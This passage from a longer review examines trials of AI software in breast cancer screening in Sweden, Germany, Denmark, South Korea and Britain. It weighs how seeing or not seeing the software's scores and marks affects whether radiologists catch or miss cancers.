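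The women also differed in how recently they had been screened. Across the whole study, 73% of examinations with software followed a mammogram about a year earlier, compared with 58% of those without. A tumour that has had only a year to grow is harder to see. In Fenton's 2007 data, sensitivity was 77% for women screened about a year after their last mammogram and 88% for those screened after about two. This difference would make the software look worse than it was, but Lehman's group adjusted for it in both comparisons. In the comparison of all radiologists, the adjustments together hardly changed the odds ratio.

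Other differences are harder to remove. Half of the 107 radiologists used the software for at least 93% of their mammograms, so for many of them the comparison relies on a small and possibly unusual set of mammograms read without it. The site where they read without it may have had better equipment, or older images more readily available for comparison. Some may have read without software mainly in earlier years, and the comparison of the 107 did not adjust for the year or for breast density, which was missing from 40% of the records without software and 14% of those with it.

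The size of the drop is another reason to doubt that missing marks explain it. Suppose the software left 15% of the cancers unmarked, a figure that allows for worse performance on interval cancers than on the manufacturer's own collection. For missing marks alone to lower overall sensitivity by 6.3 points, radiologists would have had to recall 42 fewer of every 100 women with an unmarked cancer. In Taplin's 2006 experiment, which Lehman's group cites as a possible explanation, radiologists recalled 37.4% of the women with unmarked cancers when reading alone and 30.1% with the software, according to Patient Care Online. That difference would lower overall sensitivity by only about one point. Even the 25-point gap in the 2004 British experiment, which probably overstates the harm, would lower it by less than four.

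A general reluctance to recall women does not explain the rest of the gap. Such reluctance should have led the 107 radiologists to clear noticeably more healthy women when they used the software, but their adjusted specificity was almost the same with and without it. The most likely explanation is that the software gave them little or no help in finding cancers and may have made them miss a few, and that chance or differences between sites enlarged the gap.

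The arguments made in defense of the software before 2015 cannot explain a loss in sensitivity. Nishikawa's argument could explain why the overall detection rate was the same with and without the software, since many clinics had been using it for years. Levman's could explain why a real gain in sensitivity looked small. The 15 cancers and the differences between sites would be a better basis for defending the software.

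### Records without the marks

None of these large comparisons recorded where the software had placed its marks when readers missed a cancer. The consortium recorded the radiologist's decision, whether the woman was later diagnosed with cancer, and whether software was in use. In the 2007 and 2011 studies, software use was recorded only at the facility level, and the researchers assumed that radiologists used the software on every mammogram once their facility had it.

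In Lehman's study, 375 women whose mammograms had been read with software were diagnosed with cancer after a negative result. For some, the software had presumably marked the tumour and the radiologist had dismissed the mark. For others, it had marked nothing, or only healthy tissue. Better software might have helped the second group but not the first. The CADET II researchers could separate these two kinds of case because they knew which cancers the software had marked.

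Researchers could recover the missing marks by running the same version of the software on the stored images. They could then test directly for prompt influence by comparing how often each radiologist had caught unmarked cancers with and without the software. But if 15% of cancers were unmarked, the 107 radiologists together would have read only about 35 of them without the software, too few to settle the question in Lehman's study.

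## Screening trials in which readers see the software's score

American records did not include the marks made by the software, so nobody could check whether radiologists had caught the cancers it left unmarked. Deep-learning software gives every examination a score, which a programme can store and later compare with the outcome. Four large studies, in Sweden, Germany, Denmark and South Korea, have followed women through real screening in which radiologists could see some of this output. The studies differ in what the radiologists saw, when they saw it, and how women came to be in the software group.

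### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial is the only one of the four that assigned women at random. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it divided 105,934 women from four screening sites in and around Malmö into two nearly equal groups. In one group, two radiologists read each examination without software, and the second could see the first one's opinion. In the other, one radiologist read each examination that the program Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read each examination it scored 10.

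In the trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), radiologists could see the software's score from the start, both in the list of examinations waiting and beside the images. The software marked suspicious places only in examinations that scored 8 to 10, and radiologists were supposed to look at the images once without the marks before turning them on. For examinations that scored 1 to 7, the software gave them only the score. Radiologists were also told to recall every woman whose score was in the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

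The same 16 radiologists read for both groups. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read. Differences in skill between readers are therefore unlikely to explain the results, though they might explain those of the comparisons of American clinics.

Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They reasoned that readers who know cancer is very unlikely will raise fewer false alarms, and that readers who know it is fairly likely will miss fewer cancers. This makes sense for the average woman, but it also makes readers less suspicious of the examinations in which the software has missed a cancer.

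The first report was a safety check on about 80,000 of the women. Screening found 244 cancers with the software and 203 without it, an increase of 20%. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gave the screening results for all the women. The interval cancer figures in the last row come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

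| | With software | Two readers, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women without cancer recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Screening with software found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings, and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Screening with software also found 23 more cancers in situ, none of them of the lowest grade, the kind most likely to be harmless.

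The increase grew from 20% to 29% between the two reports. The counts imply that among the last 26,000 or so women, screening found 94 cancers with software and 59 without it, although a few of these may be late diagnoses from the first 80,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the software and perhaps trusting it more, because they saw that many of the women it flagged did have cancer. Growing trust would help radiologists find the cancers that the software flags, but it could also make them more likely to miss those it scores low, about which they get much less feedback.

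### Fewer interval cancers, or at least not many more

The trial mainly tested whether halving the reading would cause more cancers to be missed. The researchers decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. In the final results, Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with software and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, which narrowly meets the criterion.

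The difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers, which news reports often described as a 12% reduction, could easily be due to chance. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with software (75, compared with 89), fewer larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 and 48), and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 and 59). These differences are encouraging, but the counts are too small to exclude chance for any of them.

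Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that sensitivity also rose from 60% to 71.1% in women with extremely dense breasts.

Sensitivity rose mainly because screening with software found 76 more cancers, and much less because 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. The software group therefore had 65 more known cancers, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number at the start. Chance may account for some of this difference. The rest presumably reflects cancers in the control group that were still undiagnosed when follow-up ended. The next screen will probably have found many of these, and some might never have caused harm.

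MASAI also compared the software with a form of double reading that may not be the best available, because its second readers could see the first reader's opinion. In the Dutch programme that tried double reading both ways, sensitivity was lower when second readers could see the first opinion than when they couldn't. The software's advantage might therefore be smaller in a programme that hides the first opinion.

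### What MASAI can tell us about independence

Interval cancers did not increase, as they should have if radiologists had become much worse at finding cancers in low-scored examinations. This is the best evidence so far that showing readers a score is not disastrous. But in the total, any extra cancers found because the software flagged them could offset any missed because it did not.

Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias in their first report, because the false-positive rate had not changed. But that rate can reveal only one kind of bias, in which readers recall healthy women because the software has flagged them. Readers who become less careful when they see a low score would miss cancers, which would not raise the false-positive rate and might lower it.

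Breaking down interval cancers by score would help only if both groups had scores, and the trial did not run the software on the control group's examinations. Lång told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (the headline reverses the result) that the team is now running it on them. The team can then compare how well radiologists did on low-scored examinations with and without seeing the score. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier images.

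The first report provides some of the answer already, because it gives the cancers found at each level of score:

| Software's score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Judging by Norwegian records, two readers without software would have found about as many cancers in low-scoring examinations as the six found by the radiologists who saw the scores. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* describes a study that ran the same version of Transpara on old Norwegian examinations. Of 949 cancers found at screening, 26 (2.7%) had scores of 1 to 7. At that rate, five or six of the 203 cancers in MASAI's control group at the time would have had low scores.

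This comparison gives no sign that readers missed the cancers with low scores, but it is too weak to rule that out. With a count of six, the true average could be from about two to 13. The low scores in MASAI also covered 76% of examinations instead of the intended 70%, so slightly more cancers should have been among them. Readers may not have found all six on the image, because 114 of the 440 women recalled with scores of 1 to 9 were recalled for a symptom they had reported, such as a lump, which does not depend on the score.

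The interval cancers cannot settle the matter either. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference between the groups as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women with software, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. In a group of 53,043, that range is 37 fewer interval cancers to 15 more. By the Norwegian figure, only about seven of the control group's 262 cancers would have had low scores. Even if the radiologists with software had missed seven such cancers, and all had become interval cancers, the trial could not have detected the increase.

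Screening with software found fewer invasive lobular cancers, 31 compared with 40, although it found more of nearly every other kind. Lobular cancers grow in thin strands and can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues note that an earlier study did not find that the software gave lobular cancers especially low scores. But they also note that a smaller Spanish study of software-supported reading found relatively fewer lobular cancers, so it would be worth checking how many of MASAI's interval cancers were lobular.

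The radiologists often overruled high scores. In the first report, 490 examinations scored in the top 1%. The radiologists were instructed to recall nearly all of these women but recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Readers who overrule a high score are still forming their own opinion, but a high score, unlike a low one, gives them something specific to examine and reject.

### Germany: a tag before reading and an alert after it

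In the German study PRAIM, which was much larger, readers saw two different kinds of software output at different times. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites and reported the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists read every examination separately, with or without the software, and a consensus conference discussed any that either radiologist found suspicious. Some of the paper's authors worked for Vara, which makes the software.

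Vara's program tagged a little over half of the examinations as "normal". The tag appeared in the worklist, so the radiologist saw it before opening the images. The program also had an alert, called the safety net, for the most suspicious 1.5%. This alert appeared only if the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious, and it showed where to look again. The remaining examinations had neither.

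The alert appeared for 2,233 examinations, and the radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them. The programme recalled 541 of these women, and 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would have been missed without the alert, which is probably too strong. In more than half of the software group, only one of the two radiologists used the software, and the other may have flagged some of the same cancers without it. Radiologists who expect an alert may also take less care over their first opinion, so the alert may have corrected some errors that it helped to cause.

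The whole group's results suggest that careless first readings were not a large problem. After adjustment, screening with software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000. If careless first readings had caused many of these misses, the overall gain should have been much smaller. However, in situ cancers made up about 0.6 of the extra 1.0 per 1,000, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant.

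These figures depend heavily on the adjustment, because the radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. Many read the "normal" examinations with it and then switched to their usual viewing program for the others, so the group read without the software included more of the suspicious examinations. The researchers noticed this during the study and changed their analysis to give most weight to readers who used both programs and to adjust for whether the software had tagged the examination as normal.

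### The cancers tagged as normal

A major advantage of PRAIM over MASAI is that the software scored every woman's examination, even when her radiologists did not use it. We can therefore compare how many cancers radiologists found among examinations the software labelled normal when at least one radiologist used the software and when neither did.

| Examinations the software called normal | At least one reader used software | Neither reader used software |
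|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.23%) | 1,162 (1.08%) |
| Women who had a biopsy | 82 | 86 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

This is the most direct evidence from real screening on whether people still catch what deep-learning software misses, and it looks worrying at first. At the rate in the right-hand column, the radiologists using software would have found 36 cancers, but they found 20, a shortfall of 45%. Readers in Taib's experiment happened to lose the same proportion when a commercial system missed a cancer.

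The match is probably a coincidence, and there are good reasons not to take the shortfall at face value. A gap at least this wide, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in 15, and Eisemann and colleagues did not adjust these counts for differences between readers or sites. The radiologists' habits could also have created the gap. An examination counted as read with software only if a radiologist submitted the report in Vara's viewer. That viewer at first lacked a zoom function useful for suspicious cases, and its annotations did not display well at consensus conferences when colleagues used another program. A radiologist who noticed something odd in an examination the software had labelled "normal" may therefore have switched to the ordinary viewer before reporting it, so that the cancer was counted among examinations read without the software.

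The recalls also give reason to doubt that the tag made radiologists complacent. They recalled slightly more women from the "normal" examinations, when complacency should have led them to recall fewer. They may have recalled different women, or the sites that used the software most may recall more readily, but it is hard to tell from these totals. The tag may have caused a few misses in Germany, but the data are also consistent with it causing none.

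Even if all 16 cancers were lost, they would equal about a thirteenth of the 204 that followed an alert. The women with those 16 cancers would have been worse off with the software, but a programme that adopted both features would still find many more cancers overall.

The radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag. Much of that difference may arise because normal images are easier to read, and the study could not time readers without the software. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may reduce false recalls through automation bias. They also calculated that if nobody read the "normal" examinations, detection would still be 16.7% higher than without software, because radiologists found only about one cancer per 7,700 of these examinations.

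PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers. These will be particularly informative for the "normal" examinations. The software scored both groups, so the researchers can count the cancers that radiologists missed in each. The interval cancers will also show how many of the 1,156 alerts radiologists dismissed were for real cancers.

### Routine use in Denmark

The Capital Region of Denmark introduced Transpara for all its screening in November 2021, so there is no comparison group from the same period. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared 58,246 women screened after the change with 60,751 screened before it. Before the change, two radiologists read each examination without seeing each other's opinion. Afterwards, one senior radiologist read the examinations with low Transpara scores, and two radiologists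 read the others with help from the software.

The radiologist's screen shows the score at the end of the examination, according to *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*, slides by the programme's head (Vejborg, 2026). The software also marks lesions in the examinations that two people read, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. A radiologist would presumably know from being the only reader that the score was low, even before the screen showed it.

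The number of readings fell by a third. Cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women, and recalls fell from 3.09% to 2.46%. The software may not explain all of these improvements. Women in the later group had waited a median of 993 days since their previous screen, compared with 845 in the earlier group, so their tumours had had about five more months to grow. Vejborg's slides group the women by waiting time, and among those who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, detection was still clearly higher with the software (9.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.4). The recall rate just before the change was also unusually high. The rate in the previous screening round was 2.5%, almost the same as with the software.

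Vejborg also reports that, up to the end of 2022, radiologists read 53,438 low-scored examinations, recalled 215 women and found 14 cancers. All 14 were new lesions or had changed since the woman's last mammogram. The radiologists could compare the new images with the earlier ones, but the software analysed only the new ones.

Earlier images give readers an advantage over software that is unrelated to skill or attention. A lump that looks harmless is much more suspicious if it was not there two years ago. This advantage may not last, because newer programs can also use earlier images. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study in which giving software the earlier images did not significantly improve its overall accuracy. But 14 cancers in 53,438 examinations would hardly affect an overall measure, so software could get better at finding cancers like these without a noticeable change in its measured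 accuracy.

A larger before-and-after study by Lauritzen and others followed 270,974 women for two years to count interval cancers. Sensitivity rose from 69.7% before the software to 73.3% with it. The "interval cancer ratio", which is the share of known cancers that screening missed, therefore fell from 30.3% to 26.7%.

That share can fall even if no fewer women have an interval cancer. Screening found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with software and 6.5 before it. Combined with the sensitivities, those rates imply about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women in both periods. As in MASAI, screening with software found considerably more cancers and was not followed by more interval cancers, but the extra detections did not reduce interval cancers by an equal amount. Here, interval cancers do not seem to have fallen at all within two years.

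### South Korea: the same reader before and after

In South Korea, one radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025) tested software there on 24,543 women. An experienced breast radiologist first read each mammogram without the software and recorded an opinion. The software's result then appeared automatically, with marks and scores for anything above its threshold, and the same radiologist decided whether to recall the woman. Each radiologist served as their own comparison, so there was no need to assign readers to groups.

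| | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Breast radiologists alone | 123 | 1,100 |
| Breast radiologists with software | 140 | 1,113 |
| Software alone | 128 | 1,535 |
| General radiologists alone (simulation) | 95 | 1,548 |
| General radiologists with software (simulation) | 120 | 1,690 |

The breast radiologists found 17 more cancers after seeing the software's output, with only 13 more recalls. They found 140 cancers and the software flagged 128, so the software had not flagged at least 12 of the cancers they found. In those cases, they had already recorded an opinion and kept it when the software showed nothing.

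However, this design is bad at revealing cases in which a reader did defer to the software. Suppose a radiologist wanted to recall a woman with cancer but changed their mind because the software had found nothing. The cancer would go undiagnosed at that screen, so the study would not count it as one the radiologist had originally found. It would come to light only if it was diagnosed later. The early Texas study of marking software had a similar weakness. The Korean results are preliminary, and a full count of interval cancers would help show whether radiologists dropped any correct suspicions.

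General radiologists, who do not specialise in breast images, took part only in a simulation, so their decisions did not affect any woman's care. The software helped them more than it helped the breast radiologists. The number of cancers they found rose from 95 to 120, but they also recalled significantly more women. Even with the software, they found slightly fewer cancers than the breast radiologists did without it.

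The general radiologists also did no better than the software alone, which flagged 128 cancers with fewer recalls. At least eight times, a radiologist saw a correct flag on a cancer and did not recall the woman. This is in a sense the opposite of automation bias. In a clinic where the reader is less accurate than the software, the reader can dismiss more cancers that the software flagged than they catch among those it missed.

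### Why the laboratory losses are hard to see in screening

In real screening, readers who saw the software's output found more cancers than before in all four countries, although readers who saw it in the laboratory did much worse on the cancers it had missed. Both results can be true because cancers that software rates as low risk but a person could still find are very rare.

| | Low-risk examinations | Cancers that readers found in them | Examinations per cancer found |
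|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (scores 1 to 7) | 30,464 | 6 | 5,100 |
| Germany, software used ("normal") | 154,891 | 20 | 7,700 |
| Germany, software not used ("normal") | 107,164 | 25 | 4,300 |
| Denmark (low scores) | 53,438 | 14 | 3,800 |

The German readers without software had no score to influence them, and they too found only one cancer for about every 4,300 "normal" examinations. The software can make readers miss only cancers that they would otherwise have found, and few of these are in "normal" examinations. In the German group without software, such examinations accounted for 25 of 1,202 cancers, or 2.1%. The Norwegian figure for Transpara was 2.7%, and Hovda and colleagues found that 1.8% of the cancers detected at Norwegian screening were in the 70% of examinations that Vara's program scored as least suspicious.

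If readers who see a low score miss 45% of such cancers, as Taib's readers did, a programme would miss about 1% of the cancers it used to find. In MASAI, that would be about three cancers among the 53,000 women screened with the software. Screening found 76 more cancers in that group than in the control group, so the total would not show a loss of three.

Taib's test set had a high proportion of cancers that the software had missed but people could find. In practice, most cancers that software scores low are also invisible or nearly invisible to people. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, 19 of the 46 interval cancers had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists who looked back at the images found no sign of cancer in 12 of those 19. The other seven showed at least some sign, although several of those signs may have been too faint to justify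 a recall.

The screening results do not contradict the laboratory experiments on how readers behave, but they show that this behaviour causes readers to miss few cancers as long as the software is good and the programme sets its threshold well. Even a 1% loss would affect about 190 women a year in England, where screening found 19,291 cancers in 2024/25. The software would probably find many more cancers than that in other women, but those 190 would have done better under the old system.

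The size of the loss could also change. Lång and colleagues warn that if trials show the software to be safe, readers may come to rely on it more and the risk of harmful automation bias may grow. Most of the radiologists in the trials were new to the software. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce it. In MASAI, 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging.

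Better software will reduce the number of cancers at risk, but it may do less for the cancers that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared MASAI's version of Transpara with a newer one on Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that people had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score hardly changed (44.5% and 45.0%). With the newer version, readers would see even fewer of the software's misses and have even less reason to doubt a low score.

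A programme could measure the effect of seeing a low score directly by hiding the score from radiologists in a random half of its low-scored examinations and comparing how many cancers they found in each half. A rough calculation based on the German rates suggests it would need about half a million low-scored examinations to have a good chance of detecting a 45% drop in cancers found. No single study has had that many, but a programme the size of England's would produce them in about four months.

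## Screening trials in which software reads separately and people settle disagreements

In MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists saw some of the software's output before they decided. A programme can instead use the software as a separate second reader and hide its output from the first reader, so that the output can influence only the people who settle disagreements.

### How the arrangement works

One person and the software each read the examination. If neither flags it, the woman is not recalled. If either does, a panel, usually of two readers, reviews the images along with the first reader's opinion and the software's marks, and decides whether to recall her.

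Suppose a woman has a faint tumour 8 millimetres wide. The first reader sees nothing unusual. The software outlines the tumour and two patches of harmless calcium. The panel recognises the calcium, compares the third spot with the woman's images from three years earlier, sees no clear change and decides not to recall her. Eighteen months later she finds a lump, which is the cancer that the software outlined and the panel dismissed.

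A panel can also dismiss a correct suspicion that only the first reader had, if it treats the lack of a software mark as evidence against it.

### ScreenTrustCAD

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, reported the first large test of this arrangement in live screening. The trial, ScreenTrustCAD, covered 55,581 women at one Stockholm hospital between April 2021 and June 2022.

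Two radiologists read every examination without seeing each other's opinion, and a program from Lunit read it separately as a third reader. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it while viewing the software's scores and outlines. Because the researchers knew which readers had flagged each woman, they could work out afterwards which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

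| First readers | Examinations flagged | Women recalled after discussion | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and software | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| Software alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and software | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist and the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9% more). This easily met the non-inferiority criterion, which allowed up to 15% fewer. The radiologist and software also flagged 21% more examinations, but the panels dismissed so many of the flagged examinations that recalls fell by 4%.

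Subtracting one row from another shows what each reader contributed. The software flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist flagged, and the second radiologist flagged eight that neither the software nor the first radiologist flagged. Replacing the second radiologist with the software gains 19 detections and loses eight. The software missed 23 of the 269 cancers, and the first radiologist, reading blind, flagged 15 of those 23. This is encouraging, but the 269 cancers exclude any that all three readers missed or that a panel dismissed.

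Finding those 15 cancers by adding the first radiologist to the software led to 695 more recalls, or about 46 for each extra cancer. The software alone would have found only four fewer cancers than two radiologists, with about half the recalls, but no doctor would then look at most of the mammograms.

The comparison is precise because every arrangement applies to the same women, but it cannot show what would happen in a programme that gave up its second radiologist. The panels recalled the eight women whose cancers only the second radiologist had flagged, so those cancers will never appear as interval cancers. The panels also had two radiologists' opinions, whereas in such a programme they would have only one.

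### How panels treat a flag from software

Dembrower's team later compared how the panels had treated flags from different readers. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results for 54,991 of the women. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Who flagged the examination | Share of women the panel recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged examinations |
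|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not software | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| Software only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Software and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Examinations flagged by only one radiologist were three times as likely to lead to a recall as those flagged only by the software, but half as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis. In the full trial, the software alone flagged 1,898 examinations. The panels recalled 87 of these women, and 19 had cancer. One or both radiologists, but not the software, flagged another 2,840. The panels recalled 855 of these women, and 23 had cancer. The software and at least one radiologist had both flagged the other 227 cancers.

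Dembrower's team suggests that radiologists rely less on software than on a colleague. This fits the earlier experiment, in which second readers overruled software more readily than they overruled a person. If panels hold software to a stricter standard, they probably dismissed some real cancers among the other 1,811 women whom only the software had flagged.

But the high yield doesn't prove this. Perhaps most findings flagged only by the software are ones a radiologist can quickly see are harmless, and a few are tumours that both radiologists missed. A panel that applied the same standard to everyone would then recall few of these women and find cancer in many of those it recalled. The researchers acknowledge that the signs may be less obvious to a radiologist. They plan to count interval cancers among the women who weren't recalled, which would help settle the question.

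The table also gives some reason to worry about cancers that the software misses. Its percentages imply that only eight or nine cancers were flagged by one radiologist but not by the other or the software, and the second radiologist flagged eight of these. The second radiologist must therefore also have flagged nearly all of the 15 cancers that the first radiologist flagged and the software missed. When the panels recalled those women, they could weigh two radiologists' suspicions against the software's negative result.

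In a programme with one radiologist, these 15 cancers would have only one flag each, and panels recalled women a quarter as often when there was only one flag. Most lone flags are false alarms, so panels would surely recall women with real cancers more often than that, but they might have missed some of the 15. Dembrower and colleagues point to an effect in the other direction. Panels may have dismissed the software's lone flags partly because they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing. With only one colleague to contradict, they might recall more of these women. The trial cannot show which effect is larger.

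### GEMINI in Aberdeen

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, an evaluation of the program Mia that covered 10,889 women screened in Aberdeen, Scotland, in 2023. Two people read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing Mia's output. If they decided not to recall a woman whom Mia had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with Mia's marks in view.

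The senior readers reviewed 1,345 women in this way and recalled 55 (4.1%), of whom 11 had cancer. These proportions are close to those for women flagged only by the software in Stockholm, despite the different program and country. Ordinary reading had found 106 cancers, so the review added about 10%, or one cancer per 1,000 women screened. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, reported a similar gain of 0.7 to 1.6 cancers per 1,000 from an extra software reading in Hungary.

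Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration, so presumably one reader had suspected something and another had disagreed. In those cases, the software may have helped more by prompting another review of that suspicion than by detecting a new spot.

The senior readers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the examinations, including three of the 11 cancers. When they decided against a recall, the most common reason (54%) was that earlier images showed no notable change. The program had not used those images, so the readers often had good grounds to overrule it. But when the results were published, the women had not yet completed the three years of follow-up needed to show how many of the 1,290 dismissals were mistakes.

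Readers who cannot see the software's answer may still know that it is in use. De Vries and colleagues note that ordinary double reading found more cancers during GEMINI than in an earlier study at the same centre (9.7 per 1,000 compared with 8.0), with fewer recalls. They suggest that the readers may have performed better because they knew about the evaluation, though longer gaps between screens after the pandemic could also explain the rise. In routine use, knowing about the software might instead make readers perform worse, as with the alerts in PRAIM.

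GEMINI only simulated replacing the second reader, using the decisions that people had recorded. In the most cautious version, the software replaced the second reader only when it and the first reader both classed a mammogram as normal. A second person still read all the others. This version would have found all 106 cancers with 37% less reading and 12% fewer recalls, so at that threshold the software had flagged every cancer that the first reader missed but ordinary screening found. There were probably only about ten of these, based on the share of cancers that second readers add in England.

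### Simulated panels and real ones

Simulations of software as a second reader rely on old screening records, which show how arbitrators settled disagreements between two human readers. If the software flags a woman whom both readers passed, the records cannot show what arbitrators would have decided, because nobody discussed her case.

Researchers get different answers depending on how they fill that gap. Kelly and colleagues counted cancers before any arbitration and calculated that using Google's system as second reader would raise detection by at least 17.7%. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a simulation with 249,402 mammograms, found sensitivity 1.58% lower when software replaced the second reader, but no clear difference when it replaced the first. Arbitration rose in both cases. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent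 reader for double reading*, the simulated arbitration rate rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had people do the arbitration. They used the same Google system and the records of 45,602 women from two of the services in Kelly's study. Working in pairs, 22 NHS readers arbitrated 8,732 cases, and their decisions did not affect any patients. For each case, the pair first looked at the current and earlier images, then saw either the opinions of the two original human readers or the first reader's opinion and the software's marks.

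The researchers counted all cancers diagnosed within 39 months of the screen. The numbers below follow from their percentages.

| When the cancer was found | Two people: flagged | Two people: recalled after arbitration | Person and software: flagged | Person and software: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screens (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
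| At the next screen (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the person and software detected 70 more cancers than readers without software, a gain of 17% that closely matches Kelly's simulation. After arbitration they detected only nine more, a difference that could easily be chance. Specificity was also about the same (96.8% with software and 96.5% without). The new arrangement was therefore non-inferior, with a margin of five percentage points, but arbitration removed nearly all of the gain in early detection.

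It still reduced human readings by 46%, once the researchers allowed for the 8.7% of women whose examinations the software could not process, but arbitrations rose by 53%. If each arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, the time saved is about 40% for the women whose examinations the software could process.

### Why the panels overruled correct flags

The software had flagged about 105 of the cancers found after the original screen, and the panels overruled 80 of those flags (76%). They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 flags (74%) on women who remained free of cancer. Among the women the software had flagged, the panels were therefore no better than chance at identifying those whose cancer would appear later.

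Many of the software's marks were wrong, so mistrust of software can't be the whole reason the panels overruled its correct flags. They overruled 93 of these flags, including 13 for cancers found at the original screen. Experts had recorded where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of those, the software had marked only the wrong place. In 24, it had marked only the cancer. In the other 24, it had marked a cancer but had also marked a false spot or missed a second tumour.

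Earlier images probably misled the panels too. Three-quarters of the women whose cancers the panels overruled had earlier images, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with software. A slow-growing tumour that looked much the same three years earlier is easy to mistake for something harmless. The software drew boxes but showed no scores, so a panel could not tell a high-scoring mark from one that had barely passed the threshold.

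Recalling every woman the software flagged would have caught these 93 cancers, but it would also have meant recalling 2,307 more healthy women, about 25 for each cancer. In roughly four cases in ten, the follow-up tests might have focused on the wrong spot. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each mark, making fewer false marks and letting the software use earlier images. With confidence values, readers might dismiss fewer correct flags, but in the laboratory experiments described earlier, readers also deferred to such values when the software was wrong.

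### When only the person flags a cancer

Warren's figures also show that panels can dismiss a cancer that a person catches and the software misses. The software failed to flag about 20 of the 352 cancers found at the original screen. The first reader had flagged about 17 of those 20, but the panels then dismissed about 11 of the 17.

The screening service had actually recalled all 11 of these women and so found their cancers. In the study, the panels could see that the first reader was suspicious and that the software had marked nothing. Some panels may have given the missing mark too much weight, as readers did in the experiments with marking software.

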